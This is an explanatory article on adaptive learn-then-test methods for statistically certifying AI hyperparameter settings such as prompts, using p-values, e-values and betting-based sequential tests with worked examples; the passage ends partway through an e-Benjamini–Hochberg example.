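# Adaptive Testing of Hyperparameter Configurations and the Data It Saves

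## What it means to certify a configuration, and why it costs data

Hyperparameters are the settings of an AI system that a person chooses, as opposed to the weights that training produces. Many can still be changed after training, such as the wording of a language model's prompt, the confidence score below which a classifier passes a case to a human, or the importance that a network scheduler gives to delay or fairness. Adaptive testing of hyperparameter configurations is a family of statistical methods for proving from test data, with few test runs, that a setting keeps the system's error rate below a limit. The tester uses the results so far to decide which setting to test next, and stops once there is enough evidence.

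These methods grew out of learn-then-test, a procedure with a fixed test budget that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues described in *Learn then Test* (2022; *Annals of Applied Statistics*, 2025). Zecchin, Park and Simeone described the adaptive version in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (2024; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025). The adaptive version keeps most of the older procedure's structure but changes the kind of evidence and the schedule of tests, so this section starts with the fixed-budget procedure.

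### Twenty prompts

Suppose a company wants a language model to read customer emails and return the order number and the type of complaint. Its engineers have 20 candidate prompts and don't know which of them work. They will accept a prompt under which the model gets at most one email in five wrong, and they will accept a 10% chance of approving something worse than that. (Zecchin and colleagues used the same two numbers in an experiment with machine-written prompts. One error in five is lax for a real product, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.)

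A configuration is one complete setting of the hyperparameters. Here each prompt is a configuration, and the 20 prompts make up the candidate set, of size $K = 20$. Running one prompt on one email and scoring the answer is one evaluation. Scoring requires a label, the correct answer for that email, which somebody usually has to write down. Labels and evaluations are counted separately, because one labelled email can serve all 20 prompts but the model has to run again for each prompt. Confidence thresholds need fewer runs, because a single run of the classifier yields a score from which the engineers can work out the result for every threshold.

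Each evaluation produces a loss between 0 and 1. In the example the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a configuration $\lambda$ is its expected loss on a new case $Z$ of the kind that the system will meet in deployment:

$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[L_\lambda(Z)].$$

The engineers observe the measured error $\hat R(\lambda)$, the average loss over $n$ test cases, which scatters around the unobserved risk $R(\lambda)$. A configuration is reliable if $R(\lambda) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha = 0.2$ is the risk limit. Certifying a configuration means concluding from test data that it is reliable, using a procedure that keeps the rate of wrong conclusions at or below an error level $\delta$, here 0.1.

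### Why the best score proves nothing

Running all 20 prompts on 100 emails each and deploying the one with the fewest errors can select an unreliable prompt. Suppose every prompt has a true risk of 0.22, so none is reliable. If each prompt gets its own 100 emails, its error count averages 22 with a standard deviation of about 4. The smallest of 20 such counts is typically 14 or 15, so the engineers would see a measured error of about 0.15, comfortably under the limit. Each measurement is an unbiased estimate on its own, but taking the minimum favours whichever prompt happened to draw easy emails.

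Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, measured how often this goes wrong. In one case, they studied a scheduler that divides a base station's radio capacity among users, with 256 configurations and a limit of 10 milliseconds on the average packet delay. They split the recorded data at random 100 times. In 66% of the splits, the configuration with the lowest measured delay exceeded the limit on the held-out part. Learn-then-test, at an error level of 0.2, never chose a configuration that did.

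They also report an image-classification test with 12 configurations and a risk limit of 0.2, in which picking the configuration with the lowest measured error broke the limit in 53% of runs, against 3% for learn-then-test. The 53% needs some caution, because in the one run they tabulate, with 10,000 test images, the best configurations had measured errors of about 0.16, and learn-then-test also chose the one with the lowest error. With that much data and that wide a margin, taking the minimum is harmless. A failure rate above one half must come from much smaller or noisier samples. The problem matters in those cases, since a developer with unlimited test data has little need of a certificate.

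The difficulty remains with smarter search methods. Bayesian optimization, for instance, uses earlier scores to propose promising settings and may well find better prompts, but its output is still a setting picked because its score looked good.

### Null hypotheses and error rates

Learn-then-test starts from the assumption that every prompt is bad and certifies only those for which the data make the assumption untenable. For prompt $j$ the assumption, or null hypothesis, is

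$$H_j : R(\lambda_j) > \alpha.$$

Rejecting $H_j$ means certifying prompt $j$. The evidence against $H_j$ is a p-value $p_j$, a number computed from the test data that is rarely small when $H_j$ is true. Precisely, if $H_j$ is true, then $P(p_j \le u) \le u$ for every $u$ between 0 and 1. If the engineers had only one prompt to test, they could certify it whenever its p-value was at most 0.1, and they would certify an unreliable prompt at most 10% of the time.

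If all 20 prompts have risks just above the limit and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one wrong certificate can reach $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. So the engineers need an error rate for the whole family of tests, and statisticians commonly use two. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that the certified set contains at least one unreliable configuration. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected fraction of certified configurations that are unreliable, with the fraction counted as zero when the set is empty.

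Holding the FWER to 0.1 also holds the FDR to 0.1, because the unreliable fraction is zero in every run without a mistake and at most 1 in the rest. But holding the FDR to 0.1 doesn't hold the FWER to 0.1. If every run certifies ten prompts and exactly one of them is bad, the FDR is 0.1 and the FWER is 1. Because FDR control is a weaker guarantee, FDR procedures usually certify more configurations.

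Definitions of the FDR differ in how they treat runs that certify nothing. Zecchin and colleagues exclude these runs from the average. No procedure can keep that average low in general, because if all 20 prompts are unreliable, every non-empty certified set is entirely wrong and the average is 1, however rarely such a set occurs. Farzaneh and Simeone count an empty set as zero, and the standard proofs bound this version.

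A procedure that never certifies anything is useless, even though its FWER and FDR are zero. The true positive rate (TPR) is the expected fraction of the reliable configurations that a procedure certifies. Comparisons between testing methods therefore fix the FWER or FDR level and count the evaluations each method needs to reach a given TPR.

### Learn-then-test, step by step

The "learn" stage is whatever produced the candidates, such as training the model, writing prompts or searching on other data. Before the "test" stage, the engineers fix the 20 prompts, the limit $\alpha$, the error level $\delta$ and the number of test cases $n$, and they set aside test data that was not used to write or choose the prompts. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees worked only when the setting was a single number and the risk moved in one direction as that number grew. Learn-then-test needs only a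 finite list of candidates, so it also works for prompts, which have no natural order.

The engineers then run every prompt on its $n$ cases, take the average loss $\hat R_j$, and convert it into a p-value. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is valid for any loss between 0 and 1:

$$p_j = \min\Big( e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R_j,\,\alpha),\;\alpha)},\;\; e \cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat R_j \rceil\big) \Big),$$

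$$h(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent cases when each goes wrong with probability $\alpha$, and $e \approx 2.718$. Both terms are upper bounds on the probability that an unreliable prompt would score this well, so their minimum is too. The exponential term, due to Hoeffding, shrinks as the measured error falls further below the limit, a distance measured by $h$. The binomial term, due to Bentkus, is the chance that a prompt exactly at the limit would produce so few errors, multiplied by $e$ so that the bound covers fractional losses as well as right-or-wrong ones.

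For a prompt with 8 errors in 100 emails, the exponential term is 0.0040 and the binomial term is 0.0023, so the p-value is 0.0023. A prompt with 20 or more errors gets a p-value of 1. The factor $e$ is unnecessary when the loss only records whether an answer is right or wrong, as it does here. Angelopoulos and colleagues drop it in their classification example and use the exact binomial probability.

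The choice of p-value is worth some care, because a loose one wastes data. Farzaneh and Simeone's experiments use a simpler bound, also due to Hoeffding, $p_j = e^{-2n(\alpha - \hat R_j)^2}$ for measured errors below the limit. For 100 test cases and a limit of 0.2, these are the highest error counts at which a prompt still passes:

| p-value | One prompt alone (p at most 0.1) | Twenty prompts (p at most 0.005) |
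|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 9 errors | 3 errors |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 12 errors | 8 errors |
| Exact binomial (0–1 loss only) | 14 errors | 9 errors |

The right-hand column applies the Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to control the FWER. It certifies prompt $j$ only if $p_j \le \delta/K$, which in the example is $0.1/20 = 0.005$. Each unreliable prompt has at most a 0.005 chance of passing, and there are at most 20 of them, so the probability that at least one passes is at most $20 \times 0.005 = 0.1$. This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the engineers can run all 20 prompts on the same 100 emails and need only 100 labels instead of 2,000.

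Bonferroni is often stricter than it has to be. If 12 of the 20 prompts are in fact reliable, only the other 8 can cause an error, and the FWER is at most $8 \times 0.005 = 0.04$. The engineers would have accepted 0.1, but they can't know beforehand that the test is this strict.

### The price in test cases

If a prompt with a true risk of 0.1, half the limit, were the only candidate, a test on 100 emails using the exact binomial p-value would certify it with a probability of about 93%. As one of 20 candidates under Bonferroni, it can make at most 9 errors, and the probability drops to about 45%. Raising the probability to 90% takes roughly 200 emails per prompt, or 4,000 evaluations across all 20 prompts.

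A prompt whose true risk is closer to the limit needs far more data. With a true risk of 0.15, the same 90% chance takes roughly 900 emails per prompt, or 18,000 evaluations across all the prompts. The number of cases grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true risk and the limit, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the cases needed. Adding candidates only mildly increases the cases needed per prompt, because the correction depends on the logarithm of $K/\delta$. It increases the total much more, because each added prompt needs its own full set of evaluations.

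### Avoiding the correction with a good order

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the error level by 20. Before looking at the test data, the engineers order the prompts from most to least promising. They test the prompts in that order, each at the full level of 0.1, and stop at the first failure. The certified set consists of the prompts that passed.

The procedure cannot certify any unreliable prompt without certifying the earliest unreliable prompt in the order, because testing ends if that prompt fails. That prompt passes with probability at most 0.1, so the FWER is also at most 0.1.

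With the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value and 100 emails, a prompt now passes with up to 12 errors, compared with 8 under Bonferroni. Angelopoulos and colleagues found large gains over Bonferroni in their experiments, mostly in tasks with a natural order. For example, raising a confidence threshold tends to lower the error rate, so the tester starts with the strictest threshold and works down. They also describe a variant that starts at several points along the list and divides the error level among those starting points instead of among all the candidates.

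The 20 prompts have no such natural order. The engineers could rank them by their scores on a separate batch of emails, but those emails then cannot count towards certification. A bad order doesn't invalidate the certificate, but it can make the certified set small or even empty, in which case learn-then-test returns no configuration. For example, if the third prompt has a true risk of 0.18, it is reliable but will usually make more than 12 errors in 100 and fail, which excludes the 17 prompts after it, however good they are.

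### Choosing from the certified set

The engineers need one prompt, but the certified set may contain several. Under FWER control, they may pick any of them by any rule, even one that reuses the test data. For example, they can take the shortest prompt to save computing, or the one with the lowest measured error. Reusing data this way would normally invalidate a statistical guarantee, but it does no harm here.

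The guarantee that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove is about the worst member of the certified set $\hat\Lambda$:

$$P\Big(\sup_{\lambda \in \hat\Lambda} R(\lambda) \le \alpha\Big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With a probability of at least 90%, then, all the certified prompts are reliable simultaneously. In that case, any prompt we choose from the set is reliable, whatever rule we use to choose it.

An FDR guarantee doesn't give this freedom. It bounds the average share of bad prompts in the set, but a rule for choosing one prompt from that set may favor the bad ones. If very short prompts tend to leave out an instruction that the model needs, then "take the shortest" could pick an unreliable prompt far more than one time in ten, even though the FDR is 0.1. A developer who plans to deploy a single configuration, chosen by some secondary preference, has good reason to control the FWER even though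 it takes more data.

### What the fixed design forbids

Suppose the engineers have a budget of 2,000 evaluations, 100 for each prompt. Learn-then-test commits them to that allocation because it must fix both the schedule of tests and their total number in advance. *Conformal Calibration* (2025), a paper on AI in wireless networks, points out that an operator whose evaluations are large network simulations or field trials must therefore run the full set on every candidate, including the weak ones.

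Suppose that after 20 emails one prompt has produced 15 wrong answers. It will almost certainly not be certified, but the schedule gives it 80 more evaluations. The engineers could drop it without harming the guarantee, since a prompt that is never certified cannot be wrongly certified. Under fixed-sequence testing, they also need not run the prompts that come after the first failure. But they may not give the 80 spare evaluations to whichever prompt looks close to passing and then compute its p-value as if they had planned the larger sample, because that p-value is valid only if the sample size does not depend on the results it summarizes.

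The same condition rules out stopping early when the results look good. An engineer who recomputes the p-value after every email, and certifies the prompt as soon as the p-value falls to 0.005, gives an unreliable prompt up to 100 chances to pass by luck instead of one. King's College London (2025), where Zecchin and colleagues developed the adaptive method, calls this a form of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the p-value comes out small.

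Suppose a prompt has made only 2 errors in its first 50 emails. If the engineers had planned to test 50 emails, the exact binomial p-value would be 0.0013, well below the Bonferroni threshold. Because they planned on 100, they can't use that p-value and must run the remaining 50 evaluations before they can certify the prompt. Zecchin and colleagues remove this restriction by replacing p-values with evidence built from e-values, whose guarantee still holds when results are checked early.

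## Evidence that stays valid when the tester looks early

The damage from checking a p-value early can be computed for a single prompt. Suppose the risk limit is 0.2, the error level is 0.1, and the prompt's true risk is just above 0.2, so certifying it would be a mistake. If the engineers wait for all 100 emails and then compute the exact binomial p-value, the prompt passes with 14 errors or fewer, which happens about 8% of the time.

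Now suppose the engineers recompute the p-value after every email and certify the prompt as soon as it is 0.1 or less. The prompt can pass as early as email 11 if it has made no errors, since $0.8^{11} \approx 0.086$. Otherwise, it can pass at email 18 with one error, at email 25 with two, and so on up to email 98 with 14. The probability that it has passed is 22% by email 50 and 29% by email 100, nearly three times the rate the engineers agreed to.

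The more often a tester looks at the data, the higher the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) studied the dashboards companies use to follow A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page. In one of their examples, the display crossed the 95% significance line even though the two versions were identical. They report that repeated looks more than double the false positive rate in tests with 10,000 observations. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* that, for most common tests, the p-value of a true null hypothesis eventually falls below any threshold if the number of observations is unlimited, so rejection becomes certain.

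Clinical trials often handle early looks by planning a few in advance and setting a stricter threshold for each. Holmes and Walker (2026) note in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* that such designs need a rigid schedule, but the engineers want to look whenever they like.

### E-values

An e-value for a hypothesis is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value reaches 10 with probability at most 0.1, because a non-negative quantity that reached 10 more often would average more than 1. This is an instance of Markov's inequality, which makes $1/E$ a valid p-value for any e-value $E$.

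Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021) point out in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* that the reciprocal of a p-value is not, in general, an e-value. If the p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, the average of its reciprocal is infinite.

The product of e-values from successive batches of data is also an e-value, so an e-value of 4 from one batch and 3 from a fresh batch combine to give 12. The product of p-values is not generally a p-value. Two p-values of 0.3 multiply to 0.09, which looks significant at the 0.1 level, but the product of two independent p-values can fall that low about 31% of the time under the null hypothesis.

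### Betting on a prompt

Imagine that the engineers start with a wealth of 1 and, before each email, bet that the prompt will do better than the limit. Their wealth after email $t$ is

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \mu_t(\alpha - L_t)\big), \qquad W_0 = 1,$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on that email and $\mu_t$, the size of the bet, lies between 0 and $1/(1-\alpha)$. A loss below $\alpha$ raises the wealth and a loss above $\alpha$ lowers it. If the prompt is unreliable, the game is stacked against the bettor, so a large fortune is evidence that the prompt is reliable.

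Zecchin and colleagues took this construction from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). It works for any quantity that stays between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of its distribution. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also prove that, for a hypothesis that fixes the average exactly, every non-negative process that starts at 1 and stays level in expectation is the wealth from some sequence of bets. The tester therefore loses little by using this form, and the main choice left is how much to bet.

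With $\alpha = 0.2$, the bet can go up to 1.25. Suppose the engineers bet half of that, $\mu = 0.625$, on every email. A correct answer then multiplies their wealth by $1 + 0.625 \times 0.2 = 1.125$. An error multiplies it by $1 - 0.625 \times 0.8 = 0.5$, so one error undoes almost six correct answers. If the prompt's true risk is 0.2, the expected factor is exactly

$$0.8 \times 1.125 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1.$$

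At a true risk of 0.3 it is 0.94, and at 0.1 it is 1.06.

The factors 1.125 and 0.5 are the ratios 0.9/0.8 and 0.1/0.2, so the wealth measures how many times more probable the answers are if the risk is 0.1 than if it is 0.2. For this kind of bet, *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) identifies the method with Abraham Wald's older sequential probability ratio test, without Wald's rule for giving up on a hypothesis.

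### Why the engineers may stop whenever they like

The guarantee rests on four steps. Assume that the prompt is unreliable, so $R(\lambda) > \alpha$.

1. Wealth never becomes negative. The worst possible loss is 1, which multiplies the wealth by $1 - \mu_t(1-\alpha)$, and this is at least 0 because $\mu_t$ is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$.
2. No email raises the wealth on average. Before email $t$ arrives, the bet $\mu_t$ is a known number and the expected loss on the new email is $R(\lambda)$. The expected factor is therefore $1 + \mu_t(\alpha - R(\lambda))$, which is at most 1.
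3. After any number of emails planned in advance, the expected wealth is at most 1, because it started at 1.
4. Stopping early doesn't change this. An engineer who quits after some email might as well stay in the game and bet 0 from then on, which freezes the wealth. Since the decision to quit depends only on results already seen, "bet as before, then bet 0" is a legitimate betting strategy, and step 3 applies to it.

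Step 4 is a version of the optional stopping theorem. The argument as given covers stopping rules that cap the number of emails, and a limiting argument extends it to rules with no cap. An e-process is a running statistic whose expected value at the stopping point is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whichever of these rules is used.

Ville's inequality follows almost at once. Let the engineers stop when their wealth first reaches $1/\delta$. By step 4 their expected wealth at that moment is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality they can get there with probability at most $\delta$:

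$$P\big(W_t \ge 1/\delta \ \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta.$$

The bound covers the whole path, however long it runs and however often the engineers look. With a bet of 0.625 each time, the prompt at the limit has about an 8% chance of reaching a wealth of 10 within 100 emails, compared with the 29% found when checking the binomial p-value just as often.

Zecchin and colleagues turn the wealth into an anytime-valid p-value, which remains a valid p-value at any stopping time:

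$$P_t = \frac{1}{\max_{s \le t} W_s}.$$

The test can use the maximum wealth because Ville's inequality bounds the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the wealth ever reaches a given threshold. So a prompt that earns its certificate at email 60 keeps it even if it then makes a run of errors. The running maximum is not an e-value, though, because its expected value under the null can exceed 1. FDR procedures that take e-values as input therefore use the current wealth.

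If the engineers test only one prompt at an error level of 0.1, they can certify it when its wealth reaches 10, which takes 20 correct answers in a row. If they test 20 prompts, the Bonferroni threshold for each is 0.005, so certifying one requires a wealth of 200, or 45 correct answers in a row.

The fixed design forced the engineers to run the other 50 emails for the prompt that made 2 errors in its first 50. With this method, the prompt's wealth after the first 50 emails is about 71, which is more than enough to certify a prompt tested alone but not one of 20. Nine more correct answers bring the wealth past the required 200, so the engineers can certify the prompt at email 59.

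They can also keep testing past the planned end. If the wealth is 150 after 100 emails, they can label another batch and continue from 150. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) emphasizes that a researcher may decide repeatedly, based on the current e-value, whether to collect more data.

### How much to bet

Any certificate produced by a sequence of permitted bets is valid, but a poor sequence may never produce one. Maximizing expected wealth is a poor way to choose bets. For a reliable prompt, the expected factor $1 + \mu(\alpha - R(\lambda))$ rises with the bet $\mu$, so this rule always recommends the maximum, 1.25. At that bet, a single wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0, and no number of later correct answers can restore it.

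The usual goal is instead the expected growth of the logarithm of wealth, an idea that John Kelly introduced for gambling. For a loss of 0 or 1 and a true risk $r$, the growth per email is

$$(1-r)\log(1+\mu\alpha) + r\log\big(1-\mu(1-\alpha)\big),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best bet,

$$\mu^* = \frac{\alpha - r}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

The bet of 0.625 is thus ideal for a prompt with a true risk of 0.1. For a prompt with a risk of 0.15, the ideal bet is half as large, 0.3125. With a bet of 0.625, that prompt's wealth shrinks in the long run, even though the prompt is reliable, because the losses from errors outweigh the gains from correct answers. The break-even risk is about 0.145, so reliable prompts with risks between 0.145 and 0.2 can be certified only through a lucky streak, usually an early one.

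The engineers don't know $r$, so they have to learn the bet as they go. The bet on each email may depend only on earlier emails. Step 2 of the proof relies on this, and the guarantee fails without it. Suppose an engineer saw each answer first and then recorded a bet of 0.625 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The wealth would grow by 12.5% with every correct answer and never fall. In a test of 20 prompts, a prompt that got half its emails wrong would be certified after about 90 emails.

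A less obvious form of the same mistake is to run all the emails and then apply the constant bet that would have worked best on them. Betting 0 keeps the wealth at 1, so the wealth under the best bet is never below 1 and is sometimes far above it. The average wealth therefore exceeds 1 even for a bad prompt.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe several strategies that learn from the past. The most direct, GRAPA (growth rate adaptive to the particular alternative), bets whatever constant amount would have maximized log-wealth on the emails so far. In general that means solving an equation numerically at each step. Approximate GRAPA, or aGRAPA, replaces the equation with a formula. Written for losses, with $\bar L$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ the mean and variance of the losses so far, it is

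$$\mu_t = \frac{\alpha - \bar L}{\hat\sigma^2 + (\alpha - \bar L)^2},$$

cut off at 0 below and at some fraction of the maximum bet above. The bet grows as the measured error falls further below the limit, and grows again if the losses vary little.

The cutoff can greatly change how fast the wealth grows. For 0–1 losses at a true risk of 0.1, the formula settles at a bet of 1.0 rather than the ideal 0.625. An error then divides the wealth by five, and the growth rate falls to less than a tenth of its best value. Capping the bet at half the maximum gives exactly 0.625. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest caps of one half or three quarters as defaults for a closely related strategy.

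Another of their strategies, LBOW (lower bound on the wealth), maximizes a guaranteed lower bound on the log-wealth. This adds a term to the bet's denominator, which is $(1-\alpha)(\alpha - \bar L)$ when the measured error is under the limit. In the same example, the bet settles at about 0.56 without needing a cap, which is almost as good as the ideal bet.

The online Newton step comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that make decisions one at a time. After each result, the method moves the bet in the direction that would have raised the log-wealth on that result, and its steps shrink as evidence accumulates.

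Computing time hardly matters to this choice. In a benchmark with 1,000 observations and 1,000 candidate averages, aGRAPA took 0.35 seconds and the online Newton step took about 12 seconds. A certification test has only one candidate average, the risk limit, so either method takes far less time than running the language model once.

The engineers can also hedge against not knowing how good the prompt is. The average of several e-processes is an e-process, so they can split the initial wealth between a bet of 0.625 and a bet of 0.3125 and add up the results. They end up with at least half of what the better bet alone would have earned. Making up that factor of two takes only about six correct answers at the larger bet.

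### A comparison of five strategies

Zecchin and colleagues compared five betting strategies on 20 control policies for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and a policy is reliable if its average reward is above 0.57, so the signs in the wealth formula are reversed and the maximum bet is $1/0.57$, or about 1.75. Three of the strategies, aGRAPA, LBOW and the online Newton step, adjusted their bets using past results. Of the other two, one always bet the maximum and the other always bet 1.

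The three adaptive strategies performed about equally well at each stage of testing, with aGRAPA slightly ahead. Betting the maximum did surprisingly well, while the constant bet of 1 had the lowest true positive rate under both FWER and FDR control.

That last result probably depends on the task. Each score is an average reward over a whole episode, so it is unlikely to be close to 0, the only value that would bankrupt a tester who always bets the maximum. If scores also vary little between episodes, the growth-optimal bet is large, and a bet of 1 is too small. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, the same maximum bet would eliminate every prompt at its first error. For their experiment with prompts, they used the online Newton step.

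### What the flexibility costs

At a sample size fixed in advance, an anytime-valid test cannot be more likely to detect a true effect than the best test designed for that size, and in practice it is less likely to. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, adds that the drop in detection probability depends on how well the bets match the true effect and how long the monitoring continues.

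In the prompt example, the loss of power is moderate. A prompt with a true risk of 0.1, tested alone on 100 emails, passes the exact binomial test 93% of the time. Betting 0.625 on each of up to 100 emails certifies it about 83% of the time. At email 100, reaching a wealth of 10 allows at most 11 errors, while the binomial test allows 14. When the prompt is one of 20 being tested, the limits are 7 and 9. Part of the loss occurs because Ville's inequality covers an unlimited run of emails, so false certificates that could come only after email 100 still count against the 10%.

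In return, the bettor stops after about 55 emails on average, including runs that reach 100 without success. This comparison favours betting because 0.625 is the ideal bet for this prompt.

The loss of power can be much larger when the tester has to estimate the effect size from the data. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with 100 normally distributed observations, in which the standard fixed-sample test detects the effect 91% of the time. A sequential likelihood-ratio test detects it 79% of the time when given the effect size in advance, and 47% when it estimates the size along the way. In Holmes and Walker's simulation, the fixed-sample test had 90% power and a representative e-process had 44%. Holmes and Walker estimate that existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice the sample to match the fixed-sample test.

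A fixed test is efficient only if the tester guesses the effect size correctly in advance. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) gives an example where a fixed test planned for the smallest effect of interest needs 2,676 observations. With that many observations, the fixed test detects an effect of that size 95% of the time, and the anytime-valid test detects it 73% of the time. But when the true effect is larger than planned for, the anytime-valid test stops after 515 observations on average, while the fixed test still collects all 2,676.

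Koning and van Meer argue that this loss of power is avoidable. Their method starts from an ordinary test with a planned sample size and tracks the probability, under the null hypothesis and given the data so far, that this test will reject at the end. This probability is anytime-valid and agrees with the ordinary test when the sample is complete, so the method loses no power at that point.

The running probability is less helpful for stopping early. Suppose a single prompt has made 2 errors in 50 emails and will be certified if it makes at most 14 in 100. The running probability is then 0.81. It reaches 1 only when the prompt has 86 correct answers, which happens at email 88 if it makes no further errors. The bettor would have certified the same prompt by email 34. Koning and van Meer use the intermediate value as the significance level for a follow-up test.

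Holmes and Walker instead reject once the running probability passes a threshold somewhat below 1, and make the final test slightly stricter to compensate. In their examples, this lowers power by about half a percentage point and typically saves about a quarter of the observations when there is a real effect.

For a single prompt with a planned sample of 100, these methods are strong alternatives to betting. They work less well when the number of emails per prompt isn't known in advance, as in adaptive learn-then-test, because the tester has to choose the final test before starting.

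## How the adaptive procedure chooses the next test and when it stops

Betting lets the engineers check one prompt after every email and stop when they like. But they have to divide their evaluations among 20 prompts. In adaptive learn-then-test, the engineers play a separate betting game for each prompt and use the wealth in all 20 games to decide which game to play next.

### The procedure

Before testing, the engineers fix the 20 candidates, the risk limit, the error level and a betting strategy, and they choose whether to control the FWER or the FDR. They also set $d$, the number of certified prompts that would be enough for them, and $t_{\max}$, the maximum number of rounds. They then follow these steps from Zecchin and colleagues.

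1. Set the wealth of every prompt to 1.
2. Choose one or more prompts to test, using only the results so far. The rule for making this choice is the acquisition policy.
3. Run the chosen prompts on new test cases and record the losses.
4. Multiply the wealth of each tested prompt by its betting factor, $1+\mu(\alpha - L)$, and leave the rest alone.
5. Recompute the certified set from all 20 games.
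6. Stop if the set holds at least $d$ prompts or if $t_{\max}$ rounds have passed. Otherwise go back to step 2.

(In the paper's printed pseudocode, the loop continues while the set holds $d$ prompts or fewer, which would collect one too many. The paper's text stops at $d$, and so does the later version by Farzaneh and Simeone.)

Under FWER control with the Bonferroni correction, step 5 certifies every prompt whose wealth has ever reached $K/\delta = 200$. Under FDR control, the engineers use a rule with lower thresholds, explained below.

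The fixed design wasted 80 evaluations on a prompt that got 15 of its first 20 emails wrong. With a constant bet of 0.625, that prompt's wealth after 20 emails is below 0.0001. The prompt would then need well over 100 correct answers in a row to be certified, so a sensible policy uses the 80 evaluations on other prompts.

### Epsilon-greedy choice

Zecchin and colleagues use a policy called epsilon-greedy. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the engineers test the uncertified prompt with the largest wealth. With probability $\varepsilon$, they test an uncertified prompt drawn at random. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ with 20 uncertified prompts, the prompt with the largest wealth gets about 76% of the tests, because the random draw sometimes picks it too.

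Suppose a run has three prompts and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Prompt A is the best, with a true risk of 0.05. Prompt B is only just reliable, with a risk of 0.15, and prompt C is unreliable, with a risk of 0.3. The engineers don't know these risks. They bet 0.625 each time, so a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a wrong one halves it.

| Round | Choice | Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
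| 1 | Greedy, three-way tie | A wrong | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Greedy, B and C tied | B right | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Greedy | B right | 0.50 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Random | C wrong | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Greedy | B right | 0.50 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| 6 | Random | A right | 0.56 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Greedy | B wrong | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Random | B right | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Random | A right | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
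| 10 | Greedy | B wrong | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 11 | Greedy | A right | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 12 | Greedy | A right | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Prompt A, the best of the three, gets its first email wrong and drops to last place. A purely greedy rule would not test it again until both B and C had fallen to 0.50 or lower. Random draws in rounds 6 and 9 let A win back some wealth, so A is in the lead when B gets an email wrong in round 10. It stays there as long as it keeps answering well. With three candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is $3/0.1 = 30$, and at a risk of 0.05 prompt A will need just under 50 more emails on average to reach it.

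With a fixed bet, a purely greedy tester usually gets back to A eventually, because the wealth of a bad leader shrinks. With bets learned from the data, it may never get back. The aGRAPA strategy lowers the bet to 0 whenever a prompt's measured error is above the limit, which leaves the prompt's wealth unchanged. Suppose an unreliable prompt starts with a lucky run that raises its wealth to 1.4, then makes enough errors to push its measured error over 0.2 while its wealth is still the largest of the uncertified prompts. A purely greedy tester would go on testing that prompt for the rest of the budget, learning nothing, and only random draws would make it test other prompts.

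They are a slow way out if there are many candidates. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ with 20 uncertified prompts, the random part reaches any particular prompt once in 80 rounds on average. Raising $\varepsilon$ rescues unlucky prompts sooner but spends more tests on hopeless ones. (In the published experiments, the smallest value tried, 0.25, did best.)

### The e-Benjamini–Hochberg rule

Bonferroni requires a wealth of 200 from each prompt, no matter how well the other 19 have done. If the engineers only need to control the FDR, they can ask for less. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard FDR method for p-values, to e-values. The adapted rule, usually shortened to e-BH, has the engineers sort the prompts by wealth, from largest to smallest, and find the largest $i$ for which

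$$W_{(i)} \ge \frac{K}{i\,\delta} = \frac{200}{i},$$

where $W_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest wealth. They certify the top $i$ prompts, or none if no $i$ qualifies.

Suppose the six largest wealths are these:

| Rank | Wealth | Threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 200 | No |
| 2 | 70 | 100 | No |
| 3 | 55 | 66.7 | No |
| 4 | 45 | 50 | No |
| 5 | 41 | 40 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | 33.3 | No |

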